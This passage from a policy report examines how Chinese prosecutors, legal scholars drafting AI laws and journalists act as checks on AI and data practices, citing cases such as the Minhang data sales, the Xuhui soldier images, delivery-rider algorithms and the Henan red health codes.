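If the tutoring app has photographed thousands of children, the mother could ask the procuratorate, China's prosecution service, to bring a public-interest case, which is a lawsuit on behalf of the public. Article 70 of the PIPL allows such a case when a company has handled personal data unlawfully and infringed the rights of many people. Only a procuratorate, a consumer organisation specified by law or an organisation chosen by the CAC may bring one. The mother can sue over her own son's photographs but not over those of other children, and a group of parents could bring a public-interest case only if the CAC chose it.

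The consumer organisations with this power are the national association and its provincial counterparts. They can be effective against large companies. In December 2017, before the PIPL existed, the Jiangsu association sued Baidu, alleging that two of its phone apps collected more information than they needed. It withdrew the suit in March 2018, after Baidu changed the apps. A state-backed body got a leading technology company to change its products for every user, which Li Xiaoliang did not achieve with his defamation suit.

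Prosecutors filed 4,086 public-interest cases about personal data in the first 11 months of 2025, according to ECNS, the English website of the state-run China News Service. They also brought criminal charges against more than 5,400 people. Prosecutors "file" a public-interest case when they open a formal investigation and can settle it without going to court, so the 4,086 may include cases that never became lawsuits. The subjects of the sample cases they published included smart parking systems, face recognition in housing compounds, doxing and the leak of dead people's data.

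ECNS describes one of these cases. Between July 2021 and March 2025, doctors and ambulance workers in Shanghai's Minhang district sold funeral businesses more than 800 sets of information about people who had died and their relatives. The businesses used it to approach bereaved families. Prosecutors opened a case on 11 July 2025. They questioned medical staff and inspected the workplaces, where they found that doctors used shared keys to log into the city's disease control system and read death reports from all over Shanghai. Ambulance workers could read relatives' phone numbers on a screen in the vehicle.

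On 31 July, 20 days after opening the case, the prosecutors sent the district health commission a "procuratorial recommendation", a formal letter that identifies an agency's failures and asks it to correct them. The commission penalised the hospital, and doctors received warnings, fines and suspensions. The ambulance workers lost their contracts. The authorities also tightened access to the disease control system and removed unnecessary personal data from the ambulance screens, which should protect families who had never heard of the case. But this account of success comes from the prosecutors themselves. The health commission also had little reason to resist, because the people it punished had been selling data without its knowledge.

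### The law of November 2026

Chinese prosecutors began bringing public-interest cases as an experiment in 2015 and nationwide in 2017. They first focused on the environment and on food and drug safety, and later expanded to data privacy (Xinhua, *China mulls refining scope, procedures for procuratorial public-interest litigation*, 2026). The national legislature adopted a dedicated law on 6 November 2026. The 53-article law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China adopts law on procuratorial public-interest litigation, effective 2027*, 2026).

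The law lets prosecutors sue either a government agency that has failed in its duties or the company or person who caused the harm. Before suing an agency, they must discuss the problem with it and then send it a recommendation that sets out the facts, their reasons and a deadline. If the agency does not comply, prosecutors have up to three months after the deadline to review the matter, or six months in a complicated case, and then 30 days to sue. If an agency ignores a two-month deadline, prosecutors could therefore sue about six months after sending the recommendation.

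Prosecutors do not send such a letter to a company. They have a year from opening the case to sue it, with a possible extension of three months. If another body also has the right to sue, prosecutors must first notify it or publish a notice for 30 days, and leave the case to that body if it decides to sue. Prosecutors can ask the court to order the company to stop the harmful conduct, remove a danger or pay damages.

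The law gives prosecutors much better access to information than any outsider has. They can question people, inspect premises and copy documents, and the company is not allowed to refuse, though they cannot detain anyone or freeze assets. They must also protect trade secrets and the "work secrets" of state bodies, so whatever they learned about a developer's training data or internal tests might never become public.

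Article 3 of the law lists ten areas in which prosecutors can sue an agency, including the environment, workplace safety, telecom fraud and the rights of soldiers. Personal data is not among them, though it is a ground for suing a company or person. If the CAC ignored a developer that had collected millions of faces without consent, prosecutors could sue the developer but would have no obvious ground to sue the CAC. Yet under Article 14, they must not open a civil case if they can protect the public effectively by urging an agency to do its job. They are therefore expected to try the regulator first, even though they have little leverage over it.

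Prosecutors may be able to use another heading. Both lists include the rights of children, women, older people and disabled people, so the Suzhou mother's case could proceed as one about children. In a case like Minhang's, where the victims were bereaved adults of all kinds, prosecutors would need a different argument if the health commission refused to cooperate. How much this matters will depend on how the Supreme People's Procuratorate interprets the law and whether prosecutors were ever willing to sue a powerful regulator over data.

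Article 15 lets any organisation or individual send prosecutors a tip, which they must handle promptly and according to law. Article 6 encourages the public to take part and subjects prosecutors' work to public supervision. But the law does not require prosecutors to tell the sender why they rejected a tip, and it provides no appeal. When prosecutors close a case against an agency or a company, they must inform the agency concerned, but the law does not mention the complainant. A complainant may request a hearing, which prosecutors can grant or refuse.

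The law preserves the rights to sue that other laws give to "relevant organisations" and lets prosecutors support their suits, but it gives non-governmental organisations no new right to sue. For personal data, the relevant provision is Article 70 of the PIPL, under which the CAC designates organisations that may sue. The law also lets prosecutors sue foreign organisations and individuals that harm China's public interest. Legislators added this provision at the second reading in June, according to Xinhua's *China further refines scope of procuratorial public-interest litigation cases in draft law* (2026). A foreign chatbot company that misused Chinese users' data could be sued under it.

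### The soldiers in Xuhui

The clearest example of prosecutors acting on a generative model's output comes from Xuhui, a district of Shanghai. In August 2025, according to Procuratorate Daily, prosecutors there found that a company's model would produce pictures of soldiers smoking, covered in tattoos or wearing revealing clothes if a user asked for them. They considered this seriously damaging to the military's image. The newspaper says they came across the problem in the course of their duties and mentions no complaint. It does not name the company or report what happened to it.

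It is encouraging that Xuhui's prosecutors were prepared to act against a developer even though Xuhui has an incubator for companies that build large models. They also treated the model itself as the problem, rather than pursuing only the users who requested the pictures. Procuratorate Daily quotes the law professor Pan Jingui, who argues that developers cannot easily claim the protection the law gives websites for other people's posts, because they shape what a model produces through their choice of training data, their design and their filters. His view is harsher on developers than the Supreme People's Court's Opinion, which adapted the rule for such websites to generative AI.

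The harm the prosecutors chose to pursue is less encouraging. An image of a tattooed soldier injures nobody physically, and an independent group testing a new model would be unlikely to prioritize it. But China has protected soldiers' reputation since 2021, when a law allowed prosecutors to bring public-interest cases over it. The new law puts soldiers' rights on both of its lists and adds a separate ground for suing people who insult heroes and martyrs. The Xuhui prosecutors already had a heading for their case, but AI does not appear in the new law, so prosecutors who found a model that helped users plan a poisoning would have to fit that case under some other heading.

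One case doesn't show what prosecutors generally do, and they may have handled others without publicising them, but their choice of model cases points in a similar direction. In November 2026, for the fifth anniversary of the PIPL, the Supreme People's Procuratorate published eight cases on personal data. IT Home's summary includes people who sold data from abroad, private detectives who hid GPS trackers on cars, an airline call-centre worker who sold celebrities' flight details, and a gang in Henan and five other provinces that tricked more than 20,000 elderly villagers into giving up their names and face data. The defendants it describes are thieves, hackers and data sellers, and none is an AI developer.

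Some of the legal arguments in these cases could still apply to AI developers. An estate agent surnamed Liu collected more than 24,000 pieces of information from adverts that women had posted to sell or rent out their homes, and sold the information abroad. According to People's Daily, the prosecutors argued that Liu was not free to resell details the women had published, because she had changed their purpose without the owners' consent. She received three and a half years in prison. A company that trains a model on people's posts also uses them for a new purpose without asking. The court's Opinion generally permits this if the use is reasonable, and selling a list of wealthy women to strangers is plainly worse than adding their adverts to a training set. But a prosecutor could start from the same principle to challenge a careless developer.

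The possible penalties are also larger than those in private lawsuits. People's Daily describes two men who broke into a cancer hospital's servers and stole more than 3.85 million pieces of patient data. Investigators could trace only 10,800 yuan of profit. After the men were convicted, prosecutors in Guangzhou brought a civil public-interest case, and the damages came to 1.5 million yuan because the data was sensitive and had spent half a year on foreign servers. If prosecutors used this method against a frontier developer with millions of users, the damages could be large enough to matter to the company.

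### Who decides whether to act

This system has advantages over the courts and the press. The mother in Suzhou does not have to prove how each photograph harmed her son or persuade an editor to publish her story. If officials take up her report, they can demand the company's records and order it to stop photographing children, which would protect every child who uses the app. The government has its own reasons to listen to her, and 20 million complaints a year should make it hard for local officials to hide a widespread problem.

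But the Suzhou mother cannot make officials act. Li Xiaoliang's complaints about Baidu did not spare him a lawsuit. If the regulator, the CAC and the prosecutors all ignored her, she could post about it online, but she could not expect a newspaper to take up her cause against them. The Party leads all three, as well as the court where she might challenge them. Citizens therefore supply much of the information, but the state decides whether anyone uses it, which leaves citizens too little control for their complaints to count as an outside check.

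This may matter little in a complaint about a refund or a housing compound's face scanner, because officials usually have no reason to side with the company. They have more reason to side with a frontier developer, whose success is a national goal. The chemist who found the nerve-agent instructions could send her evidence to the CAC, which might well act on it, since the government does not want nerve agents made in China. If the CAC decided the developer's assurances were good enough, she could turn to the prosecutors, but Article 3 gives them no heading for dangerous AI capabilities and no general category for harms the legislature did not foresee.

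## Scholars who draft AI laws

A general AI law could give prosecutors the legal category they lack for dangerous AI capabilities. China has no such law, but its legal scholars have drafted several since 2023, with numbered articles, fines and a blank for the starting date. None has official status. One of the best known is the Model Law, by a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a central government research academy. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, led the group that wrote another, usually called the scholars' draft. Zhejiang University in Hangzhou published a third in October 2026.

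### Why they write whole bills

Scholars who draft a bill have to settle details they could leave open in an essay, such as who audits a company's models, how often, and what happens if the company refuses. Officials can then copy the provisions they like. Ministries usually write the first version of a Chinese law. For example, the State Council's list of bills for 2026, translated in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), makes the central bank responsible for drafting amendments to the law on the central bank. An academic draft gives legislators a version written by people who have no ministry's powers to defend.

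Drafting a bill is also a politically safe way to criticise. The government has said since 2017 that it wants laws on AI, so a professor who drafts one is offering criticism the state has invited, which is less likely to be suppressed. If she thinks developers should need permission to train powerful models, she can include an article that requires it, without accusing any company or official of recklessness.

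Chinese scholars have drafted laws before, and a draft can take many years to lead to legislation. In the mid-2000s, a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences team led by the jurist Zhou Hanhua wrote an expert draft of a law on personal information at the request of a State Council office. The legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law in 2021.

By 2024 most academics in the field wanted an AI law, according to the editors' introduction to *AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules. Wang (2026), a CASS legal scholar, thinks the existing rules, scattered across many statutes, overlap and leave gaps, and she wants a single law designed to build trust. *Twenty-First Century*, a Hong Kong journal, published a less enthusiastic essay in June 2026. Its author accepts that China will legislate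 but argues that a law built around a list of risks would treat all AI as the same thing and let anxiety shape the rules.

### How a draft reaches legislators

Some of the work starts inside the state. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), an English translation, credits the text to a CASS research project on how China reviews AI ethics and regulates AI. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists the seven drafters of the scholars' draft by name. Six were academics, and the seventh, Cheng Ying, was a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

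Scholars also advise officials directly. The Supreme People's Court consulted some for its Opinion on AI disputes, and Zhang heads a laboratory for evaluating AI ethics and law, which the city of Beijing has designated a key laboratory. A scholar in such a post can tell officials privately what she would not publish, but outsiders cannot check whether she did or whether the officials listened.

A deputy to the National People's Congress, the national legislature, can formally submit a scholar's idea. A provincial delegation or a group of at least 30 deputies may propose a bill, and any deputy may submit a suggestion. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes a proposal for an AI law that Quan Heng and several other deputies submitted at the 2025 session. Quan is also an academic administrator, as Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and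 could use this route because he already held a seat. The proposal would have sorted AI into prohibited uses, strictly regulated high-risk systems, systems that need transparency, and low-risk systems, much as the European Union's AI Act does. The full text was never made public, but Legal Daily reported the main points on its front page, and the legislature's website reposted the article.

Anyone can comment on China's draft laws, which lawmakers normally post online for at least 30 days. Ministries do the same with many of their rules. According to People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026), the CAC consulted the public in late 2025 on rules for AI that imitates human companions. *Local Paths to AI Legislation* (2026), in the state news agency Xinhua's magazine Outlook Weekly, reports that Hangzhou and Guangdong province put AI bills out for comment between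 July and September 2026. But the CAC does not publish the comments it receives or explain why it rejected them, and people cannot comment on a national AI bill until the government releases one.

### What the drafts would require

The Model Law and the scholars' draft differ most over whether a company needs permission to develop a powerful model. The table compares the first version of the Model Law, from August 2023, with the scholars' draft of March 2024.

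| | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Permit to develop or provide anything on a negative list (Articles 23 and 24) | Licence only where another law requires one (Article 49) |
| Safety checks | Tests before release (Article 33); an audit at least every two years (Article 46) | Risk assessment before release (Article 42); yearly for "critical AI" (Article 54) |
| Incidents | Provider reports to the authority and usually tells users (Article 34) | Report major incidents (Article 43); critical AI has stricter emergency duties (Article 56) |
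| Largest general fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue (Article 61) | 50 million yuan or 5% of it (Article 82) |
| Proof of fault | Developer or provider must show it was not at fault (Article 66) | Provider must show this only for critical AI (Article 85) |
| User rights | Explanation of decisions that greatly affect the user (Article 36) | Explanation, refusal of a purely automated decision, and a new decision with human involvement (Article 35) |
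| Access for outside researchers | None | None |

A negative list names the products and services that need a permit. The Model Law leaves the list to a new National AI Office, which would weigh how important a type of AI is to the economy and society and how much damage it could do if someone attacked or misused it. Frontier models seem to meet both criteria, but the office would decide.

If they were on the list, Moonshot AI would have to apply before it started developing its next model. It would need a Chinese citizen in charge, specialist safety staff, an emergency plan and a security assessment report. It is unclear what the report could establish, since the model would not yet have been trained. The office could take about ten weeks to decide. Moonshot would have to apply again if technical improvements changed the model's risks (Article 29), and the office could suspend the permit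 after a major security incident (Article 28). The CAC's present rules do not cover a model used only inside a laboratory, so this would greatly extend state control over development.

The Model Law is looser than current practice for products not on the list. Under Article 44, providers would have to register within ten working days of offering the service, whereas the CAC now reviews chatbots before they reach the public.

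Under the scholars' draft, Moonshot could train its model without permission, unless another law required a licence. It would have to assess the risks before release. The stricter duties would begin if officials notified the company that its model was "critical AI", a category that includes foundation models above set levels of computing power, parameters or use (Article 50). A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt for many purposes. Zhang and colleagues do not give the thresholds, so officials could set them high enough to exempt every Chinese company or low enough to cover most of them.

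Moonshot would then have to register, set up a safety department and publish contact details for its head. It could carry out its yearly assessment itself or hire an outside firm. Regulators could also test the model at random and commission an outside audit when necessary (Article 62). These checks are more demanding than those in the Model Law, which says the provider "should conduct" an audit every two years but does not require an independent auditor. Officials could also order an outside audit under that law, but only after discovering a significant risk or an incident (Article 54).

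Article 77 of the scholars' draft deals with general-purpose AI, which it defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can be used in many fields. That would cover today's chatbots as well as anything more powerful. Developers must use "value alignment", meaning techniques that make a system act in line with human values. They must also regularly assess the system's safety and send the results to the authorities, but the article does not require them to publish anything.

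The Model Law comes closer to creating an outside check in Article 43. Each developer of a foundation model would have to publish a social responsibility report every year and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outside members, to supervise its research and development. No Chinese AI rule in force requires such a body for model development. But the company would set up the body itself, and the article does not specify who picks the members, what documents they may see or whether they can stop a release. Moonshot, for example, could probably comply by appointing three friendly professors and showing them a slide presentation once a year.

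Both texts would help some people who have already been harmed. Li Xiaoliang, the lawyer whom Baidu's AI described as a convict, could win more easily if Baidu had to prove it had taken proper care. The scholars' draft also lets people sue when a company rejects a request to exercise their rights (Article 40), forbids employers to dismiss workers solely on the basis of AI (Article 37) and allows punitive damages against anyone who knew of a serious safety risk and did nothing (Article 89).

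The fines could hurt even the largest companies. Alibaba's revenue is roughly one trillion yuan a year, so a 4% fine would be about 40 billion yuan, compared with the 250,000 yuan that a voice-over artist won in court. Both drafts also allow for leniency. Under Article 69 of the Model Law, a company that broke the law should be exempt from administrative punishment if its compliance system passes an evaluation. Article 93 of the scholars' draft only allows officials to reduce or waive penalties, and the company must also cooperate, correct the problem and accept punishment.

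The chemist who found a model giving out instructions for a nerve agent would gain a little from the Model Law. Article 33 encourages people to tell developers about security vulnerabilities. If the model was on the negative list, she could also report unlawful conduct to the National AI Office, which would have to verify her report promptly (Article 31), and she would have the right to ask the office for an explanation (Article 32). That is better than sending a tip to prosecutors who do not have to reply. But she could not demand the developer's test results, and Article 33 would not protect her if the company accused her of misusing its service.

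Such access has a precedent in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers demand data from very large online platforms to study certain risks. Neither Chinese team adapted the idea to AI developers, and both drafts would let only prosecutors and officially approved organisations bring public-interest lawsuits, as the PIPL does.

### How industry's concerns shaped the texts

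Version 2.0 of the Model Law followed in April 2024, this time from several universities and legal institutes. Akin's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) reports that this version still required licences for AI on the negative list and registration for all other AI. It separated the two categories clearly to avoid excessive compliance costs that might unsettle the industry.

The scholars' draft goes further to accommodate developers. Article 24 would let them train models on copyrighted works without permission or payment if they mark the source and the use differs from the work's original purpose, does not interfere with its normal use, and does not unreasonably harm the owner. The Supreme People's Court has since left open whether such training requires permission or payment.

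The exemptions for open-source AI matter more for safety. Under Article 90, a company that provides a foundation model can be liable if it knows, or should know, that someone is using the model illegally and fails to act, but the article exempts open-source models. Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" and scientific research from the whole law. If the open-weight models of DeepSeek and its rivals count as free and open-source AI, a company could avoid the duties for critical AI by giving its most powerful model away, though its own chatbot or paid service might still be covered. The draft does not define "free and open-source AI" or explain how the exemption fits with Article 50, which covers large foundation models.

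One can reasonably argue for some exemption for open models, because a university group that shares a small translation model can't afford a safety department, and outsiders can examine an open model more easily than a closed one. But nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so the largest open models need assessment before release at least as much as closed ones do.

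Zhejiang University's draft, from its law school and three associated research institutes, also tries to satisfy both users and companies. According to Caixin, it is meant to settle questions such as whether an AI company may train on an illustrator's work without permission, where a provider's responsibility for wrong answers ends, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can gather evidence. Scholars told the magazine that the draft protects users with specific provisions and responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. The complaint about procedures before launch matters most for frontier safety, because a check can prevent the release of a dangerous open-weight model only if it happens beforehand.

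### The bill the government has not published

The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law among the bills being prepared for the legislature. In April 2024 Akin inferred that the draft would go to legislators that year, but bills on the preparatory list have no such deadline. The 2025 plan dropped the draft law and mentioned only advancing legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

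In a May 2025 commentary in Legal Daily, translated by Geopolitechs, Zhang argued that the new wording did not make an AI law less important or urgent. She said the government wanted to coordinate a general law with narrower ones on data, algorithms and particular uses. She pointed out that other laws, including the stamp tax law, had disappeared from annual plans and passed later. Her examples show that a bill can survive being left out of a plan, but not that this one was still advancing. She also had an obvious interest in believing that it was, because she had led a team that drafted an AI law.

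The government became more explicit in 2026. In its plan of 11 May, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. But that promise is in the preface, and the list that follows, in National Law Review's translation, includes no AI law, either among the 14 bills for submission or in the longer set in preparation. In its own plan, published the same day, the legislature told the relevant bodies to proceed with research and drafting but said the date of any debate would depend on circumstances, according to Legal Daily.

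On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, again promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law, along with narrower laws on data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin, which reported her remarks, noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI. The commission is also one of the AI industry's main promoters, so her announcement suggests that officials see the law partly as industrial policy.

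Not all scholars want the government to hurry. Zhi Zhenfeng, another CASS legal scholar, told Legal Daily in July 2026 that China should first make narrower rules for particular problems, then write a unified law once it understands the technology, its uses and the existing regulation well enough, though he gave no date. He wants to emphasize encouraging innovation and remove legal obstacles to AI development. He also wants to move the present rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment into higher-ranking laws, which would make them harder to ignore. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) published excerpts from the interview in English.

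Provinces and cities are writing their own AI laws. Outlook Weekly describes bills at various stages in Jiangsu, Guangdong and six cities. All have titles about promoting AI or its industry, but they contain more safety rules than the first such local laws, which Shenzhen and Shanghai passed in 2022. Jiangsu's bill would make AI providers explain decisions that affect people's rights in areas such as healthcare, finance and justice. Hangzhou's would require companies to assess whether their algorithms are fair and explainable.

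Hangzhou matters because DeepSeek and Alibaba are both based there. But the city is poorly placed to restrain them because it depends on them for jobs and prestige, and its bill has a chapter on encouraging open-source AI. Local rules are also weaker than national laws, as Quan's proposal noted. People who worked on the local bills told *Outlook* that only national legislation could settle the main questions about liability and citizens' rights.

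### What changed between April and July 2023

There is no official AI bill to compare, so the best test of outside influence is the CAC's rules on generative AI. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, took comments until 10 May and released the final text on 13 July. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. Legal scholars and companies objected that no one could promise this about billions of pages collected from the internet. The final text only requires companies to take effective measures to improve the data's quality and accuracy.

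The CAC also removed the draft's three-month deadline for retraining a model after it had produced forbidden content, and its fines of up to 100,000 yuan for cases other laws did not cover. The final version made explicit that models not offered to the public were exempt.

The scholars had asked for the change to the training-data rule, but that is weak evidence that they caused it, because the companies wanted it too. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but six other government bodies joined it in issuing the final rules, including the planning commission and the ministries for industry and for science and technology. These bodies had their own reasons to protect developers. All of these changes also eased the demands on companies, so the episode does not show that the CAC would tighten a rule because scholars wanted it to.

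Similar wording in a scholars' draft and official rules can be misleading evidence of the scholars' influence, because the scholars may have borrowed from the rules. Article 45 of the scholars' draft tells developers to take effective measures to improve the quality of training data and enhance its "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". This is almost exactly the language of the CAC's final rules, published eight months earlier. The draft's system for notifying companies about harmful content also resembles the one the Supreme People's Court adopted in 2026, but both come from the Civil Code. The Model Law's independent supervisory body has a precedent in the PIPL, which requires very large platforms to set up an outside body to supervise their protection of personal data. If a future AI law includes such a body, the CASS team may deserve credit for applying the idea to foundation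 models, but not for the idea itself.

### Independent critics or insiders?

The drafters are arguably the closest thing China has to independent critics of AI policy. They publish their proposals under their own or their institutions' names, in enough detail for anyone to find the weak points. The Model Law would have required permits to develop some kinds of AI, and the government has not adopted anything comparable. The drafters kept asking for a general AI law after the State Council's plan no longer included one. People's Daily Online reported that in December 2025 Zhou Hui, a CASS scholar who works on the Model Law, published an article on his institute's website calling a sound legal framework AI's "safety valve".

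The scholars' draft also puts some limits on the state. Government bodies could use AI's conclusions only as a reference in administrative decisions (Article 69), and the same would apply to courts in judicial work (Article 70). If an official in Chengdu refused someone a business licence, he could not defend the decision merely by saying that AI had made it. Article 74 would require a specific purpose and sufficient necessity for biometric recognition, and give priority to other methods where they work equally well. It makes no explicit exception for the police. Lao Dongyan objected to a face scanner at the gate of her compound, and this article would give every resident a similar argument.

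But if the police broke these rules, Article 84 would leave it to a higher state body or an AI regulator to correct them. Zhang and colleagues' draft does not create an independent commission or give citizens a new way to sue over surveillance, and it leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission. The Model Law places even weaker checks on the state. It encourages government agencies to lead the way in using AI and makes the outcome of national security reviews final. It also makes the National AI Office responsible for both developing and managing AI, so an office that received a complaint about a company's unsafe model would also be supposed to help that company succeed.

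These features support the other view of the drafters, that they are insiders who help the government write the rules it already wants. The drafters work at state universities and institutes, and officials can ignore their advice or stop asking for it. The two main teams overlap in a small professional circle. Zhang, Cheng and Zhou all contributed to the work of Yang and colleagues. Article 68 of the scholars' draft would create an official committee of AI experts, including experts in law, and some of its drafters would be natural candidates for that committee. Both drafts assume that the state should decide which dangers matter, and the Model Law's list of forbidden content begins with inciting the subversion of state power (Article 14).

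The insider view fits the evidence better, but that doesn't mean the scholars are insincere or useless. A legal academic who wants to influence a Chinese law has to draft one that ministries could accept, and a draft with independent inspectors and a ban on police face recognition would probably reach nobody with the power to pass it. This compromise is a particular problem for frontier safety. Scholars have been most specific about copyright, liability and users' rights, where companies, judges and customers already bring them disputes. They have less to say about what a developer should do when an internal test reveals a dangerous capability, partly because they have no right to see the tests. Article 38 of the Model Law would require AI service providers to keep their risk records for at least three years, but it gives outsiders no right to see them.

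## Chinese journalists, online outcry and company insiders

Somebody has to learn of the AI accidents that developers don't report. In China, journalists sometimes do this with official approval. The Communist Party calls critical reporting "supervision by public opinion" (*yulun jiandu*). It expects such reporting to expose problems that the government wants to solve, and it decides how far reporters may go. Within those limits, journalists and angry citizens have forced companies and officials to change how they use algorithms, sometimes within days.

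### How a critical story gets out

Only a few Chinese outlets still investigate technology companies at length. Caixin covers business and finance. Southern Metropolis Daily, a state-owned paper in Guangzhou, has examined how apps handle personal data. Sixth Tone belongs to a state-owned group in Shanghai and publishes in English, so it has more influence on foreigners than on the Chinese public. A handful of magazines and business outlets such as Yicai also do some of this work.

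A reporter usually proposes a topic to her editors, who know the current propaganda directives and judge whether the story is safe. If the authorities object after publication, they can order websites to delete the story and can punish whoever approved it. In March 2020, the monthly magazine *Renwu* ("People"), run by a state-owned publishing house, took this risk when it interviewed Ai Fen, a doctor who had been among the earliest to pass on news of Covid-19. According to Chuang (2020), a left-wing collective that writes about Chinese labour, the interview disappeared within hours, but readers reposted it with emojis or reversed word order to get past the censors.

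A story that survives censorship reaches most of its readers through Weibo and WeChat. If it becomes a trending topic, state media may report it, which other outlets take as a sign that the subject is safe to cover. The company or official concerned then finds it much harder to stay silent.

### The delivery riders

*Renwu* published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System" on 8 September 2020, after six months of research. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled almost 98% of China's food delivery market and employed millions of riders, mostly through contractors. Their algorithms decided which rider took each order and how many minutes the rider had to deliver it. Riders who arrived late lost pay and could lose their jobs.

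A former manager of a Meituan delivery station told *Renwu* that the longest time allowed for three kilometres fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders kept up by speeding, running red lights and riding against the traffic. One in Shanghai estimated that he would deliver half as many orders if he obeyed the law. Sun Ping, a CASS researcher, told the magazine that shorter limits were the most important cause of the growing number of accidents. In the first half of 2019, accidents involving delivery services killed five people and injured 324 in Shanghai alone, according to Yao's *Delivery riders trending for wrong reasons*.

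The reporters could show this without the companies' code, because riders could describe what the app told them to do and the police had accident figures. An Ele.me supervisor also admitted to *Renwu* that when staff overrode the algorithm, they did so to make conditions harder for riders.

The article drew more than three million views on Weibo. Ele.me responded the next day with a button that let customers offer to wait a few minutes longer, and promised not to punish couriers with good records when they delivered late. Hours later, Sixth Tone reported, Meituan promised to add an eight-minute buffer. Many people complained that Ele.me had passed the responsibility to its customers. State media kept pressing the platforms, and Bai Yansong, a leading television presenter, told them to treat workers as people instead of machines.

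*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) traces the government's slower response. In July 2021, seven government bodies told platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set delivery times and to adopt a "moderate" one. They also told platforms to keep riders' income above the minimum wage and encouraged them to help riders join insurance schemes. A month later, the CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, and the final rules took effect in March 2022. One provision requires companies to protect workers' pay and rest when using algorithms to assign work.

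Meituan and Ele.me also had to register their dispatch algorithms with the CAC. In their public entries, Meituan claims that its system displays the longest of four estimated delivery times, and Ele.me claims that its system does not use the minimum. Outsiders cannot check either claim against the code. But an employee at one of the companies confirmed that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top engineering priority.

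The article almost certainly caused the companies' first concessions, which came within a day. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) attributes them to media exposure. The link to the rules of 2021 is weaker. In November 2020 the CAC urged companies not to make consumers "prisoners to algorithms", which Chuang read as an echo of the title of *Renwu*'s article, and the July 2021 document addressed several problems the magazine had described. But riders' strikes had also risen from ten in 2017 to at least 45 in 2019, by one labour group's count, and in January 2021 an Ele.me rider set himself on fire because the company had withheld 5,000 yuan in wages.

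The government was also in conflict with the big platforms. In late 2020 it cancelled the stock-market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and it later fined Meituan $530 million for breaking competition law. Sheehan and Du doubt that officials commissioned the *Renwu* article, but they think the authorities might have considered it too inflammatory a few years earlier, when the government was championing these companies. Most likely, officials already wanted to restrain the platforms, and the article gave them a specific abuse to correct.

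Riders had much less freedom than the magazine. Police detained some who tried to organise strikes, and according to The Nation's *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm*, censors quickly suppress news of such protests. In 2017 the companies had also stopped building their own workforces and begun to hire through labour firms, which Caixin says reduced their liability for workers' claims. A rider could tell his story to *Renwu* under a pseudonym, but had little chance of forcing the same changes through a strike or a lawsuit.

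### The red health codes

In 2022 the culprits were officials. During the pandemic, people in China had to show a health code on their phones to use public transport or enter public places. A green code let them move freely, and a red one meant two weeks of quarantine. Thornton explains in *Grid Meets Web* that Alibaba and Tencent helped develop the apps, but that local governments could alter the rules and add their own data.

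That April, four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing money. Depositors protested in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, on 23 May and planned to gather there again on 13 June. As the date approached, their health codes began to turn red. China Digital Times collected their accounts, including one from a man whose code was green half an hour before his train arrived and red when he tried to leave the station.

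The depositors then did something close to an outside test of the system. Some scanned Zhengzhou's codes from other provinces, and their health codes turned red even though they had not left home. Travellers who were not customers of the four banks entered the city without trouble, and official data showed no Covid risk areas there. Infection control could hardly explain this pattern, so the depositors could make a strong case without seeing the software.

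Their complaints spread on social media on 13 June. Two days later, related hashtags on Weibo had tens of millions of views, according to Hong Kong Free Press's *China Covid pass system allegedly used to block protest* (2022). National state media also attacked the practice, and a commentary in the *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid, called it possibly illegal.

Zhengzhou's discipline inspectors announced an investigation on 17 June and published their findings on 22 June. Officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom were outside Henan. The inspectors removed Feng Xianbin, who had made the decision with his deputy, Zhang Linlin. They demoted Zhang and disciplined three others. Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China's Health Code System* (2022) identifies the five as four officials and a data company executive.

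The evidence that exposure led to punishment is much stronger in the health code case than in the riders' case. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that the inquiry followed complaints online and to the media. The punishments came only nine days after the first wave of complaints. In Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, one depositor says that her code and four relatives' codes turned green on 14 June, after a day of intensive coverage and before any inquiry had begun.

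Going to court instead would probably not have worked, because Feng was a deputy head of the city's political-legal committee, a Party body that supervises judges. Thornton reports that one resident filed an administrative petition against the provincial health authority. By then, the press and the public had shown that they could get results faster.

But the success was limited. The inspectors did not explain how officials had obtained the banks' customer lists. A Shanghai lawyer, Chen Zhi, pointed out that the punishments were internal to the Party and did not settle legal responsibility. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that codes turned red again in early July and many turned green as soon as their owners called the city's hotline. When several thousand depositors gathered in Zhengzhou that month, police and men in white shirts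 beat many of them.

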